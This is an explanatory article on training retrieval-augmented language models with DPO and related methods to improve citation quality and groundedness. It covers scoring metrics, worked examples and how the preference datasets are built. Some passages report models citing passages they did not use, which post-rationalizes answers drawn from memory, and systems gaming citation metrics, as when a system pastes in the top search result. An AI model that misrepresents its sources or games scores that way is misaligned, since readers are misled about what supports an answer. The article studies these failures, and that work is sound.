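# Preference optimization for citation quality and groundedness in retrieval-augmented language models

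## What is a well-attributed answer, and how is it scored?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents for each question and adds them to a language model's input, so that the model can answer from them. These documents are called the retrieved context. Without them, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Many RAG systems also prompt the model for inline citations, which name the supporting document after each statement so that readers can check it.

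Models attribute their answers unevenly. They leave sentences uncited, cite passages about something else, and mix in facts from training. Preference optimization is one remedy. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, one better supported than the other, and adjust the model's weights to make the better kind more likely. They mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO). Whether this training helps readers depends on what "better supported" means and how developers can judge it for thousands of pairs.

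### One question and three passages

Take the question "Which planet has the most moons?" and suppose that the search system returns three short passages:

- **Passage A**, from an encyclopedia: "In March 2025 astronomers announced 128 more moons of Saturn, which brought its total to 274, the most of any planet."
- **Passage B**, from a news story of February 2023: "With twelve newly confirmed moons, Jupiter now has 92 and has overtaken Saturn."
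- **Passage C**, from a page about planetary rings: "Saturn's rings consist mostly of water ice."

A model might reply, "Saturn has the most moons (A)," where (A) is a citation. A reader could want the statement to be true, the retrieved context to support it (groundedness), the citation to lead to the supporting passage, and the model to have used that passage to reach its answer. Papers often conflate these four properties, but any one of them can hold while the next fails.

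Suppose the model adds that Saturn's largest moon, Titan, is bigger than Mercury. This is true but not grounded, because no passage mentions Titan. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) created this situation by having ChatGPT answer from memory, then attaching to each sentence the best-matching passage from the top 100 search results. On everyday "why" and "how" questions, these answers covered 18.6% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 12.0% when ChatGPT read five retrieved passages first. But the attached passages fully supported only 15.5% of the sentences, compared with 51.1% when ChatGPT read the passages first.

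If the reply is "Saturn has the most moons (C)," the statement is grounded because passage A supports it, but the citation is wrong because passage C is about rings. Gao and colleagues saw this problem in the original LLaMA models, which had no instruction training. The models could copy facts from the passages but cited the wrong passages or none.

It is harder to tell whether a model used the passage it correctly cites, because the text can be the same either way. A model that would have answered "Saturn" with an empty context may write the answer from memory and then cite passage A because it agrees. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal influence on it. They call citing a document after the fact post-rationalization. A citation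 is weak evidence that the model used the passage. In the experiment behind *Cited but Unused* (2026), the passages gave a different value from the one a model had learned in training, so a model that still gave the learned answer must have taken it from memory. The four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of such claims, within a few points of the rate for claims that did come from the passages. These citations were wrong, but the same habit would have produced correct citations with the original passages, which would have agreed with the models' memory.

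An answer can also be properly cited and supported by its source but still be false. "Jupiter has the most moons (B)" repeats its source exactly, and the model may well have drawn it from there, but the source is out of date. Passage A contradicts it, so checking only the cited passage would miss the error. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, found this problem in GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that backs each answer with a verbatim quotation from a web page. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan. On TruthfulQA, an adversarial set of questions on which models tend to repeat falsehoods, human raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative.

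Some authors use "faithfulness" for the match between a statement and its cited document, which Wallat and colleagues call citation correctness. A paper that reports a gain in "faithfulness" may therefore have measured only this match, rather than how the model arrived at the statement or the citation.

### From human raters to attribution checkers

Most current scoring is based on the criterion "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*." The source need not contain the statement word for word. For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, then "George Harrison was 25 years old when his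 album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes, because his age follows from the two dates.

The test is harder to apply to conversation, because a sentence like "He was 25 years old" has no definite meaning alone. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply it to what the sentence means in context, with the pronoun resolved and the missing details filled in. Their annotators first read the output without the source and decide whether they can understand it. They then see the source and judge whether it supports all of the information, so one unsupported detail fails the whole output. The team hides the source at first because it found that annotators would otherwise use it to interpret vague sentences. The criterion deliberately leaves out the quality of the source and the truth of the statement, so "Jupiter has the most moons (B)" passes if source B supports it, even if the statement is false.

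Menick and colleagues used such judgements as a training signal. Paid raters saw a question with two candidate answers, each consisting of a claim and a quotation. They marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then picked the one they preferred. From 33,242 rated pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a rater will prefer. They used it to select the best of many sampled answers and as the reward for reinforcement learning. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of a filtered set of factual questions and 67% of a filtered set of explanatory ones. This work trained on preference pairs more than a year before DPO. Menick and colleagues also state that nothing in the method guarantees that the quoted evidence is the reason the model made its claim.

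Human raters cost money, and a second laboratory cannot easily reproduce their judgments. So Gao and colleagues built a benchmark called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), which replaces them with an attribution checker. An attribution checker is a classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. ALCE uses TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on six collections of sentence pairs with entailment, fact-checking and paraphrase labels. The checker takes the cited passage and its title as the premise and the language model's statement as the hypothesis. It outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

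A checker of this kind tests only one of the four properties, whether a citation supports its statement. It has no access to the question, the uncited passages, outside facts or the inner workings of the model that wrote the answer. Given the whole retrieved context as the premise, the same classifier can also test groundedness, but not truth or use. ALCE has no counterpart to the stage in which annotators ask whether a sentence makes sense alone, so it checks a statement such as "Its total reached 274" with the pronoun unresolved. Gao and colleagues found that the checker agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of judgements for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision.

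### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE splits an answer into statements, normally at sentence boundaries. It then scores citation recall, which measures how much of the answer the citations support, and citation precision, which measures how many of the citations are relevant. For a statement *s*, *C* is the set of passages it cites, and φ(premise, *s*) is the checker's output.

**Citation recall.** A statement scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(all passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements.

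An answer's **citation precision** is the average score of its citations. A citation *c* scores 1 if its statement *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not "irrelevant", and 0 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support *s* alone (φ(*c*, *s*) = 0) and the other citations in *C* support *s* without it (φ(the rest of *C*, *s*) = 1).

This three-sentence answer to the question about moons has four citations: "Saturn has the most moons of any planet (A). Its total reached 274 in March 2025 (A, C). Its largest moon, Titan, is bigger than Mercury (B)."

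| Sentence | Cited | Do the cited passages together entail it? | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn has the most moons | A | Yes | 1 | A: 1 |
| The total reached 274 | A, C | Yes | 1 | A: 1, C: 0 |
| Titan is bigger than Mercury | B | No | 0 | B: 0 |

In the sentence about the total, passage C scores 0 because it does not support the figure and passage A supports it without C. Passage B scores 0 because the statement that cites it is unsupported. Citation recall is therefore 2/3, or 66.7%, and citation precision is 2/4, or 50%. Many papers combine the two into a citation F1, their harmonic mean, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does. The F1 here is 57.1%.

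Small edits to this answer show what the scores reward. Deleting the citations to B and C raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 66.7%, because an uncited sentence counts against recall and has no citation to count against precision. Deleting the sentence about Titan as well raises both scores to 100%, although the answer loses a true fact that the reader may have wanted. If the Titan sentence is instead kept but joined with "and" to the one about the total, and passage A is cited for the whole, the joined sentence fails because A supports only half of it. Recall and precision both fall to 50%, although the reader gets the same facts as in the original answer.

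The precision rule does not penalize redundant citations. Two passages that each fully support a statement both score 1, because Gao and colleagues observed that human writers often cite more than they need and that readers may welcome the extra citations, for example in medical advice. Passages that support a statement only in combination also score 1, as in "Jupiter had overtaken Saturn by February 2023, but Saturn had 274 moons by March 2025 (A, B)", which needs both. But the rule can wrongly penalize partial support. If a fourth passage contained only the words "Saturn has more moons than any other planet", and the model cited it beside A for a sentence giving both the ranking and the figure of 274, it would count as irrelevant, though a human would probably call it a reasonable extra reference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and report that no model they tried could reliably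 recognize partial support.

Neither score accounts for how important a statement is. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about how long a character in *The Choice* spends in a coma. The model cited sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which the question already contained, but not for "three months", the only thing the user had asked for. When a system cites word by word like this, many trivial citations can raise the average.

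A system can also get high citation scores without writing a good answer. Gao and colleagues tested a system that simply pastes in the top search result and cites it. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, its citation recall and precision were both 99.4%, against 73.6% and 72.5% for ChatGPT with five passages. Pasting only the first two sentences gave 98.7%. ALCE also scores fluency and correctness, which helps detect such tricks. The two-sentence version covered 18.9% of the expected answers, against ChatGPT's 40.4%. The full passage covered 35.1%, though, and its weakness showed mainly in its fluency score. Someone who reads only the citation and correctness columns of a results table could mistake the full-passage version for a strong system.

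### The test sets, and what "correct" means on them

ALCE draws 1,000 questions from each of three existing collections and supplies no training data. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found nine studies that had reused ALCE and only one other benchmark that had been used more than once, so a large share of the comparable results on citation quality come from these questions. *ASQA* (2022) introduced one of the three collections, with long-form answers to 6,316 ambiguous questions. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) added ExpertQA, which is not part of ALCE, in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* to test models on questions unlike their training data.

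| Test set | What it asks | How correctness is scored |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Factual questions with several readings, such as when the US broke away from England (declaration in 1776, treaty in 1783) | Share of the expected short answers that appear word for word in the response |
| QAMPARI | Questions whose answer is a list, such as the films with Gong Li in the cast | Precision and recall against a reference list; five correct items earn full recall |
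| ELI5 | "How", "why" and "what" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | Share of three claims, taken from the reference answer, that the response entails according to TRUE |
| ExpertQA | Questions that specialists wrote about their own fields | Coverage of three claims taken from each reference answer |

Scores on different datasets are hard to compare. ChatGPT, given five passages, reached a citation recall of 73.6% on ASQA, 51.1% on ELI5 and 20.5% on QAMPARI. Papers may also report different metrics on the same dataset. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) reports only recall on QAMPARI because its models write one long answer instead of a list whose items could be counted to compute precision.

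The term "correctness" overstates what most of these measures capture. On ASQA and ELI5, the score measures recall, so it reflects completeness more than truth. It rises with each expected point the response covers but does not fall when the response adds something false. On ELI5, the score also relies on TRUE, the same checker that grades the citations.

Song and colleagues also object that this kind of correctness rewards a model for ignoring its documents. Suppose a question has four expected answers and the retrieved passages contain two. A model that keeps to the passages can score at most 50%, while one that recalls the other two answers from training can reach 100%, even though a system meant to answer from sources shouldn't do this. This limit applies on ALCE, where Gao and colleagues found that the top five passages contain 56.8% of the expected answers on ASQA and 9.6% of the expected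 claims on ELI5. Given five passages, ChatGPT scored 12.0% on ELI5, more than the passages contained. Some of that excess may be noise from the checker, but most of it more likely came from memory, given how well ChatGPT did without any passages.

To fix this, Song and colleagues count only the expected answers that the retrieved passages contain. In the example with four answers, the old measure gave 50% both to the model that reports the two answers from the passages and to a model that gives only the two from memory. The new measure gives the first 100% and the second 0%. Song and colleagues average the new score once over the questions the model answered and once over the questions the passages can answer, then combine the two averages into an F1 score. They call a question answerable if some of the retrieved passages entail at least one of the expected claims. With five passages per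 question, 610 of the 948 ASQA questions in their test are answerable, but only 295 of the 1,000 from QAMPARI are, and they treat a refusal as the right response to the other 705.

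## How does direct preference optimization learn from two cited answers?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the question, the retrieved context and the tokens already written. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set of good example answers and adjusts the model's weights to make them more probable. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which for SFT is the negative logarithm of the example's probability:

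SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

Here x is the input (the question and its documents), y is the example answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. The logarithm of π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. In "Saturn has the most moons (A)", the choice of passage A is one of about eight terms in that sum. SFT also doesn't use examples of bad answers. Making A more probable makes the other passages less probable, because the probabilities add up to one, but nothing in the data identifies citing C as a mistake.

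Each preference pair includes an answer with a mistake alongside a better one. Developers usually train on these pairs after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, first taught a model the format of a cited answer with 6,330 examples, then trained it on preference pairs.

### From a preference to a loss

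Before DPO, developers usually worked in two stages, as Menick and colleagues did for GopherCite: first a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can replace both stages. Their derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which every answer has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

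P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Reinforcement learning would look for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from where it started. The starting point is the reference model π₀, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

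π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model π* therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the answer's reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the results add up to one. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

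Z(x) depends only on the question. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so it drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, π, in the place of π* and chose the loss that makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. With Δ(y) for the log-ratio log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), the result is:

DPO loss = −log σ(β · (Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)))

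The quantity inside σ is the margin. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected answer's to −3. The model now gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times the probability that the frozen reference model gives it, and the rejected answer about a twentieth of its reference probability. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. When training began, the model was identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

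β sets how far the model must move to satisfy the data. If β were 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, and there would be little left to gain. A smaller β leaves more pressure to depart from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts.

The training update raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a strength proportional to σ(−margin). This weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 in the worked example and close to zero once the margin is large, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have less and less effect. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weight, its summaries became long repetitions of the word "when".

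The formula does not refer to documents or citations. Anything the model learns about groundedness comes from which answer the developers prefer and how the two answers differ.

### Two answers that differ only in a citation

If the preferred answer is "Saturn has the most moons (A)" and the rejected one is "Saturn has the most moons (C)", the two answers contain the same tokens up to the letter. Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the terms for those shared tokens are equal and cancel in the margin, leaving only the model's choice between A and C. *TAB-PO* (2026), on preference training for structured outputs, shows the same cancellation in the gradient, which determines how the weights change.

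Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.30 at this point and C a probability of 0.50. If training moves them to 0.60 and 0.20, the log-ratios are +0.69 and −0.92, the margin is 0.16 at a β of 0.1, and the loss is 0.62. To reach the loss of 0.47 in the worked example, the odds of A against C would have to rise about 150-fold. DPO therefore trains strongly on this one choice, whereas under SFT every other word in the sentence would also have contributed to the loss.

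If the model gives the shared words "Saturn has the most moons" a low probability, the pair does not directly raise it because of the cancellation, whereas SFT on the preferred answer would. That probability can still change indirectly, because the same weights produce every token. *TAB-PO* adds a term to the loss that restores the probability of low-probability shared tokens.

Cancellation also stops where the answers diverge. If both then continue with "Its total reached 274", the same words follow different citations, so their probabilities can differ and leave small terms in the margin.

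### When the wording and length differ too

Now suppose the rejected answer is "Based on the search results provided, it appears that Saturn is the planet with the largest number of moons (C)". The two answers differ from the first word, so no terms cancel exactly. If training makes the opening phrase about 150 times less probable and doesn't change the choice between A and C, the margin is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47, as in the worked example. The model has learned to avoid that phrase without learning anything about citing.

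This can happen because DPO in effect gives each token a reward, equal to β times its log-ratio, and adds these up, as *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out. That paper puts extra weight on the tokens that differ between two closely matched answers. *DCRM* (2025) instead scores whole pairs, giving higher scores to those whose answers differ a lot in quality relative to the total distance between them. It measures distance by the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other and by the gap between their probabilities under the reference model.

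A pair of answers that differ only in their citations comes close to that ideal. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs by keeping every statement in a model's answer and replacing only the citations. The better citations still tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of the right text. To prevent this, the team inserted random citations from nearby sentences into the rejected answer when its citations were shorter. Citation recall alone might not reveal this shortcut, because the attribution checker evaluates all the cited passages together and extra passages can only add to its evidence.

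DPO also has a problem with length in tasks that don't involve citations. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human comparisons in which the preferred answers were only slightly longer, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO the answers were twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training data, and a smaller β made them longer still. To correct this, they added α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|) to the margin, where |y| is an answer's length in tokens and α is a small constant. A pair whose preferred answer is longer starts with a higher margin and so has less influence on the weights. This kept lengths much closer to those of the SFT model.

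Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO itself depends on length, so biased data may not be the whole cause. A longer answer adds more terms to the sum, so it can change the margin more. Their version down-samples the tokens to remove this effect, and they report gains of 5% to 12% over DPO on general benchmarks.

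For cited answers, extra length can raise the correctness score, but each added statement needs a citation of its own.

### Comparing answers one statement at a time

Li and colleagues narrow the comparison from whole answers to single statements, in a method they call Automatic Preference Optimization (APO). An answer y consists of statements s₁ to sₙ, and its probability is the product of theirs, each given the statements before it:

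π(y | x) = π(s₁ | x) · π(s₂ | x, s₁) · … · π(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the answer's log-ratio is the sum of its statements' log-ratios:

Δ(y) = Δ(s₁) + Δ(s₂) + … + Δ(sₙ)

At this step, the published derivation mistakenly adds the statements' probabilities inside the logarithm instead of multiplying them. Two statements with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.1, not 0.7. The next line splits the logarithm into a sum of logarithms, which works for a product but not for a sum. Correcting the error does not change the method. The derivation also assumes that both answers have the same number of statements, so that each preferred statement has a rejected partner.

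APO then averages over these partners:

APO loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ −log σ(β · (Δ(sᵢ⁺) − Δ(sᵢ⁻)))

Li and colleagues leave "−log σ" out of their printed formulas. The formula here applies it to each pair of statements before averaging, because theirs averages over the pairs as separate training examples, which implies that each pair gets its own "−log σ". If it were applied after averaging, the loss would be ordinary DPO with β divided by n, and the statements would have no separate influence.

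Suppose an answer has three statements with margins of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, meaning that training has moved the model toward the rejected version of the last one. DPO adds the margins to get 0.5 and gives all three statements the same weight, 0.38. APO gives the first two a weight of 0.38 each and the last 0.62, before dividing by three, so well-cited statements no longer reduce the weight on an unsupported one. In APO's training data, both versions of a statement also follow the same earlier statements, so everything before the statement cancels exactly.

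### Both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It falls whenever the gap widens, even if the model becomes less likely to write the preferred answer. In the example with one differing citation, two quite different results of training are possible:

| What follows "Saturn has the most moons" | Before training | Intended result | Unwanted result |
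|---|---|---|---|
| (A), preferred | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| (C), rejected | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| (B) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| No citation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The unwanted result has the lower loss, even though the model now cites the right passage less often than before and cites the outdated story about Jupiter most often.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, they trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token answers. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When they trained the smallest model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No"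 dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In their explanation, the update moves the model along the difference between the two tokens' internal representations. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so subtracting one representation from the other removes much of that meaning, and what is left may point towards something unrelated or opposite.

Two citation markers are also similar, since both name a document at the same place in a sentence. By the same reasoning, training on A against C might weaken the tendency to cite, which both answers share. This is only an inference, as Razin and colleagues did not test citations.

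*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that DPO behaves as intended when two answers differ only in their last token, but that a one-token difference in the middle will probably make both answers less likely. A citation in the middle of a long answer is closer to the second case. The one-token experiments of Razin and colleagues suggest that DPO does not always behave as intended even in the first.

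*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers also fell on a test set after DPO. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the lost probability tends to move to answers that were already likely before DPO, which makes the quality of the SFT stage important. For a citation model, those already likely answers could include old habits, such as leaving a sentence uncited.

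How much displacement matters in practice is less clear. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement must often be benign there. They also found that the number of token edits between two answers did not predict displacement, while a measure based on the model's internal representations of the two answers ranked groups of pairs in exactly the order of how much displacement they caused. But they ran this test on general chat data, where the two answers usually differ throughout, so it is weak evidence about pairs that differ in one marker.

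Their experiment on refusals is a stronger warning. They trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses, and in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. The training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the probability of the preferred answer, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the most dissimilar answers raised refusals further. Li and colleagues use a related safeguard in APO, returning to the SFT loss at fixed intervals during preference training, with the stated aim of limiting overfitting and text degradation.

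### What IPO and SimPO change

The overfitting that worried Li and colleagues comes from pairs with a certain winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only an infinite difference in reward can explain an answer that always wins, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Human raters disagree, but an attribution checker that labels pairs by a fixed rule gives every pair a certain winner. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the open-ended loss with a target:

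IPO loss = (Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²

IPO uses τ where DPO uses β, and when τ is 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. The worked example has exactly this gap, so its IPO loss is zero and training on the pair stops, while DPO would keep widening the gap. A wider gap would raise the IPO loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains the motivation for IPO: without a separately learned reward model, DPO loses a source of regularization and may converge on a single answer.

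IPO does not prevent displacement, however. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers but not how far either one moves from the reference model. Razin and colleagues saw the same falls with IPO as with DPO. IPO also has no clear advantage in quality. In one test on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, a Mistral model trained with IPO had a length-controlled win rate of 11.8% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 15.1% for one trained with DPO.

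That comparison comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, whose own method scored 21.5%. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β · log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − β · log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻| − γ)

Dividing by length removes the advantage of having more terms, and γ is the minimum margin by which the preferred answer's score must exceed the other's. The loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied training data to do that.

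SimPO suits long retrieved contexts mainly because it uses less memory than DPO, which has to run both answers in each pair, with all their documents, through the model and the frozen copy. Chuang and colleagues chose SimPO for this reason and trained on contexts of up to 25,600 tokens. The saving isn't essential, since developers using DPO can calculate the frozen copy's probabilities once in advance and then unload it.

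SimPO also changes what happens to shared text. If the preferred answer has 104 tokens and the rejected one has 100, each shared token counts for 1/104 on one side and 1/100 on the other. The two don't fully cancel, and the small remainder lowers the probability of the shared words. Citation-only pairs avoid this if both answers have the same length, which gives developers another reason to balance the lengths, as Chuang and colleagues did.

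## Where do the preferred and rejected answers come from?

Menick and colleagues paid people to compare GopherCite's answers, but most later developers build their pairs automatically. Some instruct a model to write one good answer and one bad one. Others collect answers a model has already given, then find or correct what is wrong with them. Either way, which answer counts as better may depend on a prompt, a reference answer, an attribution checker, the model's own probabilities or a person, and each sets a different standard for the trained model.

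The question about moons shows how much the results can differ. Its three passages are A (Saturn has 274 moons, the most of any planet), B (an outdated story that puts Jupiter ahead with 92) and C (Saturn's rings are mostly water ice). The moon pairs below are illustrations, not examples from the published datasets.

### APO: errors written to order

Li and colleagues' APO method compares answers one statement at a time. They get most of their rejected statements by asking a model to make a mistake. They started with 27,103 questions and instructions from seven existing collections. Most were general instructions or conversations, and only 2,333 came from ASQA. For each one, they retrieved passages from Wikipedia and had their fine-tuned model write an answer with citations.

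A second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG, then labelled these answers. Self-RAG is trained to judge retrieved text by outputting special tokens. This critic marked whether each passage was relevant to the question and whether each citation supported its statement. Li and colleagues kept a statement only if every passage it cited was marked relevant.

The next step depends on whether the cited passages support the statement. If they do, the procedure adds any other retrieved passage that the critic considers supportive. The fine-tuned model then writes three new versions of the sentence:

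1. a good version, from the enlarged set of supporting passages;
2. a bad version, from ten irrelevant passages picked out of 100 further search results;
3. a bad version, from the supporting passages, with an instruction to make a particular kind of error.

Each bad version forms a pair with the good one. If the cited passages do not support the original statement, the model writes only one bad version, using the other passages and an error instruction, so the statement yields a single pair. The procedure produced 95,263 pairs, about 3.5 per question.

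The error instructions cover three mistakes. For a fabrication, the model has to ignore the evidence but stay relevant to the unfinished answer. For a mistaken synthesis, it has to mix up the entities and relationships in the passages. For an omission, it has to leave out something important, as in the prompt's example of a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich that lists only peanut butter and bread.

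If the good version for the moons question is "Saturn has 274 known moons, the most of any planet (A)", the rejected ones might be:

- **Irrelevant source:** "Earth has one natural satellite", written from a further search result about the Moon.
- **Fabrication:** "Saturn has the most moons because its gravity captures passing comets (A)."
- **Mistaken synthesis:** "Jupiter has 274 known moons, the most of any planet (A, B)."
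- **Omission:** "Saturn has many known moons (A)."

The sentence with the omission is fully grounded, and an attribution checker would pass it. A pair like this teaches the model to prefer the more complete of two supported sentences, so it trains completeness rather than groundedness. The irrelevant-source pair also differs from its description. The published algorithm stores each pair with the passages originally retrieved for the question. The page about the Moon is not among them, so during training the sentence about Earth is unsupported as well as irrelevant.

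The critic screens the original statements, but the algorithm doesn't check the rewritten ones. It labels each rewritten sentence as preferred or rejected according to the prompt that produced it, so the label is correct only if the model followed the prompt. A model asked to confuse two passages may accidentally write a true sentence, and one asked for a supported sentence may add details from memory. The prompt for good sentences also contains the line "Don't use any evidence that can be directly retrieved from the evidences we provided", which contradicts the rest of the prompt. The word "can" is probably a mistake for "cannot".

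### Trust-Align: errors observed in a model

For their Trust-Align method, Song and colleagues collected the mistakes a model made when trying to answer properly. They took about 10,000 questions from the training sets of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. To favour questions that need documents, they grouped similar questions and had Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, score each group from 1 to 7 for how hard its questions are to answer without extra information. They sampled mainly from groups that scored 4 or more.

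For each question, the team retrieved 100 documents and picked five that together contained as many of the expected answers as the full hundred. They used the attribution checker TRUE to record which claims in the reference answer each document entails. They then recombined the documents so that the same question appeared with documents supporting different shares of its reference claims. For unanswerable versions, they chose documents that resemble the supporting ones but entail none of the claims. They also shuffled the documents to keep the model from learning that citations to certain positions are more often right. This gave 69,503 sets, each containing a question and its documents.

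The preferred answers come from the reference claims. Suppose the reference answer to the moons question contains two claims, that Saturn has the most moons and that it has 274, and passage A entails both. GPT-4 writes the claims up as a natural answer and labels each claim it uses. Software then replaces the labels with citations to a small set of documents that covers the claims, giving "Saturn has the most moons of any planet, with 274 (A)". If the documents entail no reference claim, the preferred answer is a refusal.

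Under this rule, a set containing only passages B and C counts as unanswerable, because B's answer to the question, Jupiter, is not in the reference. "Jupiter has the most moons (B)" therefore counts as an error, even though it is grounded and correctly cited. Nothing in the two passages shows that B is out of date, so the model could recognize this only from its parametric knowledge, which the method is meant to keep out of the answer. Such cases are probably a minority, since they need a source that contradicts the reference answer.

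To get the rejected answers, Song and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the source datasets and ran it on all 69,503 sets. It made no error on 28,518 of them. The other 40,985 answers contained at least one of five errors, and each error adds to a severity score:

| Error | Answers affected | Contribution to severity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an answerable question | 8,786 | 0.50 |
| Answering an unanswerable question | 13,067 | 0.50 |
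| Inaccurate or missing claims | 14,783 | 0.40 × (1 − correctness) |
| Unnecessary citations | 12,656 | 0.34 × (1 − citation precision) |
| Citations that do not support the statement | 9,592 | 0.26 × (1 − citation recall) |

The last three errors often occur together, and 19,132 answers had at least one of them. Suppose the model answered the moons question with all three passages and wrote "Jupiter has the most moons (B, C)". This answer covers none of the reference claims, which adds 0.40 to its severity. Passage B supports the statement, so citation recall is 1 and adds nothing. Passage C is irrelevant, so precision is 0.5 and adds 0.17. The total is 0.57, slightly worse than refusing to answer. A correct answer citing A and C would have a severity of 0.17.

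The weights 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26 match each error type's share of the three types' combined count. More common errors therefore get larger weights, whether or not they do more harm to readers.

The team ranked the faulty answers by severity and kept the worst half for answerable questions and the worst half for unanswerable ones, which left about 19,000 pairs. All 13,067 faulty answers to unanswerable questions have a severity of 0.50, so the formula gives no basis for choosing which half to keep.

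In Trust-Align, the reference answers and TRUE determine which answer is better, and GPT-4 only supplies the wording. The rejected answers show errors that LLaMA-2-7B makes without being prompted to. But Song and colleagues used the same pairs to train nine models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Phi families, so eight of them learned to avoid another model's mistakes.

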